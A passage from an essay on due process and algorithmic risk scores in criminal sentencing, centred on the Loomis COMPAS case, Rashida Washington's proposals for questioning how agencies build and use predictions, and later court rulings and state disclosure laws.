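Field trials don't rely on that last assumption. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe one in Virginia, where researchers randomly chose pretrial agencies to adopt supervision guidelines based on a risk tool. Defendants at those agencies were nearly twice as likely to be released, and those released were less risky on average than released defendants at other agencies. In a Philadelphia trial, a probation department used a tool to reduce the burden on people under supervision without a significant rise in reoffending. In both trials, some people faced lighter restrictions because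 of the score.

The PSA had little overall effect on the judge's decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin, where Kosuke Imai and co-authors ran a randomised trial in which the judge saw the scores in some cases and not in others. A later analysis of the trial found that the scores did not significantly improve the accuracy of decisions about cash bail, and that following the tool alone would have been less accurate than leaving the decision to the judge. One possible reason for the contrast with Virginia is that the agencies there adopted guidelines on what to do with a score, while the Dane County judge was free to ignore it.

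## What should a defendant be able to demand before a score counts?

When the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Loomis's challenge, it relied on the principle that nobody is better placed than the defendant to correct a presentence report. Washington argues that this principle fails when an algorithm produces part of the report. Defendants can correct facts about their own lives, but they have no special knowledge of how software turns those facts into a score.

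### The rule from State v. Skaff

The principle comes from *State v. Skaff* (1989), which gave defendants a due process right to read the presentence report before sentencing, according to the Wisconsin State Legislature's notes to the statutes. The reason is that the defendant is the person most likely to notice that a conviction in the file belongs to someone else. The right is narrow. Under another ruling in the same notes, a defendant who never received the report gets a hearing only if the court had a blanket policy of refusing access and applied it to them, or if they personally asked for the report before sentencing and the court refused.

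The Loomis court extended this reasoning to COMPAS, concluding that because Loomis could check the facts behind his scores, he could also refute, supplement or explain the scores themselves. Washington objects that being able to check the facts didn't make him able to do this. Even if all 21 answers in his report were right, his scores would still have depended on how Northpointe weighted them.

In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Katyal (2019) points out that the court never addressed how COMPAS weighted the answers. In *Algorithmic Injustice*, Freeman (2016) argues that the court misapplied its own precedents and gave defendants no real protection.

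The court treated Loomis differently from Skaff because the judge in Skaff could read a report that the defendant could not, whereas neither Loomis nor his judge could see the formula. So the state had not shown the judge anything that it hid from Loomis. But the Skaff rule is useful because it lets somebody in the courtroom catch mistakes, and nobody in Loomis's courtroom could have caught a mistake in the calculation.

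### Data science reasoning

Washington's slides list data science reasoning next to statistical and inductive reasoning as a way of connecting evidence to a claim. It includes arguments about how an organisation used a prediction, as well as how it computed one. In the article's abstract and the slides, she names several topics for such arguments, which a defence lawyer might turn into questions like these:

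- Whom did the tool compare this defendant with, and do those people resemble defendants in this court?
- Why did the tool put the defendant in a particular group, and which criteria control the ranking?
- What did the agency buy the tool to do?
- Is the agency using it for that purpose, and in the way the developer intended?
- Do the staff who produce the scores and the judges who read them know what they mean?
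- Has anyone checked the tool against known outcomes, and can outsiders repeat the check?

The questions about purpose and training would have helped Loomis, because the prosecutor cited a pretrial score at his sentencing. The COMPAS practitioner's guide may also have become less helpful. *Hiring Fairly in the Age of Algorithms* (2020) cites the legal scholar Leah Wisser, who found that a section on understanding the scores disappeared from the guide between 2012 and 2017.

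Near the end of her Silicon Flatirons talk, Washington quoted the Russian proverb "trust, but verify", and her slides propose verifying a tool in two stages. Someone first checks the tool with test data, normally cases that the developer did not use to build it, and then proves the result with open data so that others can repeat the check. The second stage mattered in the ProPublica dispute, where another researcher could find the mistake in ProPublica's two-year data only because ProPublica had published the data.

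Washington writes in the abstract that these arguments "could support due process claims", so a judge wouldn't necessarily have to exclude a score whenever a question goes unanswered. A modest requirement would give defendants the information and let them argue that the score deserves little weight. A stronger one would make the state justify the score. This would follow naturally from Washington's view that the agency is best placed to explain how an assessment fits one person, though she doesn't mention the burden of proof in the abstract. For example, Loomis and the state disagreed about how COMPAS used gender, and under the stronger requirement the state would have had to settle the point.

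Defence lawyers showed some interest in the article, but there is little evidence of it. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's post about it doesn't mention any lawyer using its arguments or any judge accepting them. Washington is concerned that a score can mislead even when every input is right. Vogeler almost reversed this idea when she summarised it for FindLaw's readers as "garbage in, garbage out". That phrase is about bad inputs, which the Loomis court already allowed defendants to challenge.

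### Can the agency explain the score?

An agency may be better placed than a defendant to explain a score but still unable to. Mulligan and Bamberger (2019), in *Procurement as Policy*, argue that governments that buy these systems through ordinary procurement often know little about how the systems work. That may be why the state could tell the justices in *Loomis* so little about COMPAS.

Northpointe disputes this. Its researchers wrote in 2020 that every agency using its tools already has full access to the risk variables, logic and scoring process. If they are right, Wisconsin's corrections department could have explained Loomis's scores, and the state has less excuse for not doing so.

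Ellen Goodman, who spoke on the same panel as Washington in 2018, presented a direct test of what agencies can produce. Her team sent 43 open records requests to public agencies in 23 states about six predictive programs, including the PSA but not COMPAS. The responses were:

| Response | Agencies |
|---|---|
| Provided no documents, or said they had none | 25 |
| Provided some documents, typically training slides and materials | 6 |
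| Did not respond | 6 |
| Provided confidentiality agreements with the vendor | 5 |
| Gave a very complete answer, with everything but the code | 1 |

Goodman found several reasons for this. Vendors gave governments very little documentation, and agencies accepted overly broad claims of trade secrecy. The officials who handled records requests didn't use the algorithms, and those who used them didn't understand them. A municipal court in Mesa, Arizona, replied that the Arnold Foundation owned and controlled the information about the PSA and that she should ask the foundation.

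A defendant can sometimes get more information than a member of the public, because a judge can order the state to hand over evidence. But an agency can't hand over a document it never obtained or wrote. Goodman proposes that governments refuse deals that don't include continuing documentation, limits on trade secrecy, and ownership of the data and records. Her list of useful disclosures covers purpose, policy trade-offs, validation and training. It doesn't require the source code, which makes it easier to reconcile with a company's commercial interests.

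### Tracing a prediction before its release

Washington's 2023 book starts earlier, before an organisation releases a prediction to the public. The table lists the five stages of her prediction supply chain. A different organisation may make the choices at each stage. The COMPAS examples apply her scheme but are not hers.

| Stage | What the organisation does | Example from COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
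| Source | Finds data and checks its quality | The defendant's file and interview |
| Model | Decides what to predict and what can stand in for it | Using new arrests to represent reoffending |
| Compare | Decides which people count as similar | Choosing the six-state comparison group |
| Optimise | Sets priorities and accepts trade-offs | Deciding where "high risk" begins |
| Learn | Applies the results and determines who benefits | Using a corrections tool to choose a sentence |

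Washington wants regulators and organisations to be able to trace data through each stage. Buyers of athletic clothing did something similar when they made subcontractors name their suppliers, and they discovered labour violations. She compares auditing a finished algorithm to doing a forensic analysis of poisonous hot dogs, when food regulations could have prevented the harm. In the Robodebt scheme, for example, the application form did not require people to enter their income, and many left it blank. An official tracing the data could have noticed this before the government sent out any debts.

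Washington's preference for tracing makes sense for a new tool, but defendants face tools already in use, and tracing can't replace audits. A trace would have revealed Wisconsin's use of a comparison group from other states, but not the false positive rates ProPublica found, because someone had to wait two years and count who was arrested. The two methods complement each other, since an agency that documented each stage before releasing a tool would have the records a defence lawyer needs later.

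Washington and Lauren Rhue, an information systems scholar, had already written about the early release of AI systems in *AI's Wide Open* (2020). The paper, which doesn't discuss courts' risk scores, takes its main example from Boeing's 737 Max. The plane's automated system, MCAS, could push the nose down based on a reading from one sensor. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and two crashes killed 346 people. Rhue and Washington conclude that artificial intelligence in the public interest should rely on many signals, involve a broad range of people and be "legible to the last person in the chain". They also require outsiders to verify that a system works beyond the laboratory.

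The legibility condition applies most easily to courts. The last person in the chain could be the judge who uses the score or the defendant who serves the sentence, and neither can see how COMPAS weighs its inputs. Rhue and Washington also warn that human control means little if people have no real opportunity to intervene. Pilots had only seconds to override MCAS. A sentencing judge has far more time, but the Loomis court relied on judges to disagree with a score when necessary, which is hard to do without knowing what produced the score.

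Washington wants organisations to produce predictions differently and to account for them. She does not ask for a ban, because she thinks prediction can serve the public interest.

### Would disclosure help people manipulate the result?

*Competing Algorithms*, an article in the University of Chicago Law Review, argues against full transparency because people who can see exactly why an algorithm went against them can retrofit data to get a different answer. For example, a defendant's expert could try hundreds of formulas on the published cases until one fitted those cases well and also gave the defendant a low score, even though that formula might fail on new cases.

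The article proposes a competition instead. The state would set aside untested data in a "lockbox", both sides would build algorithms, and the court would prefer the one that better predicted the outcomes in the lockbox. Neither side could adjust its algorithm to fit the lockbox data because neither would have seen it.

This is a good objection to publishing every case, but Washington's proposal could accommodate it. She already calls for verification with test data in her slides, so an agency could publish most of its cases and keep the rest for testing. A defendant who knows the comparison group and the weights still has little scope to falsify the facts, because nobody can change an old conviction. The concern is more serious for interview answers, which are easier to change.

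In a competition between algorithms, a public defender would need money and experts to build a rival for a client. The judge would learn which algorithm predicts better across many cases, but not whether the agency used its algorithm properly or how many false positives to accept.

### Tools that are already open

Another reply is that much of the information is already public. The Appeal's *Risk Assessment Explained* notes that anyone can get the questionnaires and training manuals for even the most secretive commercial tools. The weights are often harder to find, but the PSA's are public too. So a lawyer who finds that the file wrongly lists a missed court date can recalculate the client's PSA score before the hearing.

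Publishing the tool's formula answers the complaint that the arithmetic is secret, but not most of Washington's other questions. It doesn't show how often people with the same score are rearrested locally, whether staff calculate scores correctly, or why a county attached certain release conditions to a score. So an open formula makes data science reasoning easier, but lawyers still need local records to apply that reasoning. Goodman's exchange with the Mesa court concerned this same tool.

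### Fair procedure in an unfair system

Washington looks for faults in how an organisation made or used a prediction. In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Ben Green (2021) argues that even a perfectly accurate risk assessment would be unjust in some respects. Black defendants in the data reoffend at higher rates, which he attributes to unequal conditions, so such a tool would label more of them high risk and courts would detain more of them. He accepts that it could help low-risk Black defendants whom a judge might otherwise stereotype, but argues that it would also make the inequality look natural, as if the only question were whether the tool had measured each person correctly.

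Better procedure could make this worse. If a defendant receives every document, questions the agency's expert and still loses, the detention will look more legitimate than before. Washington's method can expose a bad comparison group, but it offers little help to a defendant whose high score accurately reflects risk caused by poverty or past discrimination. She acknowledges this problem when she writes in her book that "math cannot solve all social problems", but her procedural proposals are not designed to fix it.

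Civil rights groups have combined both positions. In July 2018, more than 100 organisations signed a Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights statement opposing pretrial risk assessment tools, but adding that any tools courts still use should be transparent, independently validated and open to challenge by defence lawyers. This seems the most sensible response to Green's argument. People can campaign against the tools and still want a defendant whose hearing is tomorrow to be able to question the score. Stronger procedure may also weaken a tool's authority, as happened in a juvenile case in Washington, D.C., where a judge rejected a violence risk assessment after defence lawyers challenged its scientific basis.

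### The law since Loomis

The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's case in June 2017, leaving the Wisconsin ruling in place. The same year, the Kansas Court of Appeals decided *State v. Walls*, in which a trial court had let a defendant see only a summary of the risk assessment it used to set his probation conditions. The appeals court held that this violated due process because he couldn't check the assessment's accuracy. The ruling entitled Walls to see more than the summary, but no more than Loomis, who had seen his own answers.

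A federal judge in Texas came closer to Washington's position in 2017. Houston's school district used a private company's secret algorithm to score teachers and could dismiss those with low scores. The judge let the teachers' due process claim proceed because they had no meaningful way to verify their scores. The judge reasoned that the company could keep its trade secrets, but that the district might then have to stop using the scores to dismiss teachers. The Loomis court could likewise have let Northpointe keep its formula and barred judges from using the result. But the Houston case settled, and a trial judge's ruling on teachers doesn't bind courts in criminal cases.

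In 2018, the Iowa Supreme Court refused to decide a due process challenge to risk assessment in *State v. Gordon* because the defendant hadn't raised it at sentencing. Lawyers therefore need their objections ready at sentencing, when they have the least time to investigate a tool. An article listing those objections could help them even if no appeals court cites it.

Some legislatures have gone further than the courts. A 2019 Idaho law lets the public inspect the data and records used to build and validate pretrial tools. It also entitles defendants to review all the calculations behind their own scores, and prevents developers from using trade secrecy to block disclosure in court. The law that ended cash bail in Illinois in 2023 requires courts that use a pretrial tool to give the defence its scoring system, and lets defendants challenge the tool's validity. The Washington State Office of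 the Chief Information Officer led a work group with a broader task, which included recommending how agencies should notify people about automated decisions and how people could appeal them.

Other lawmakers have focused on getting courts to use the tools. Brookings' *Algorithms and sentencing* describes state laws that require risk assessments, and the American Law Institute's 2017 model code on sentencing also supports their use. The disclosure rights in Idaho and Illinois apply before trial, so neither law would help a defendant who, like Loomis, challenges a secret score at sentencing.
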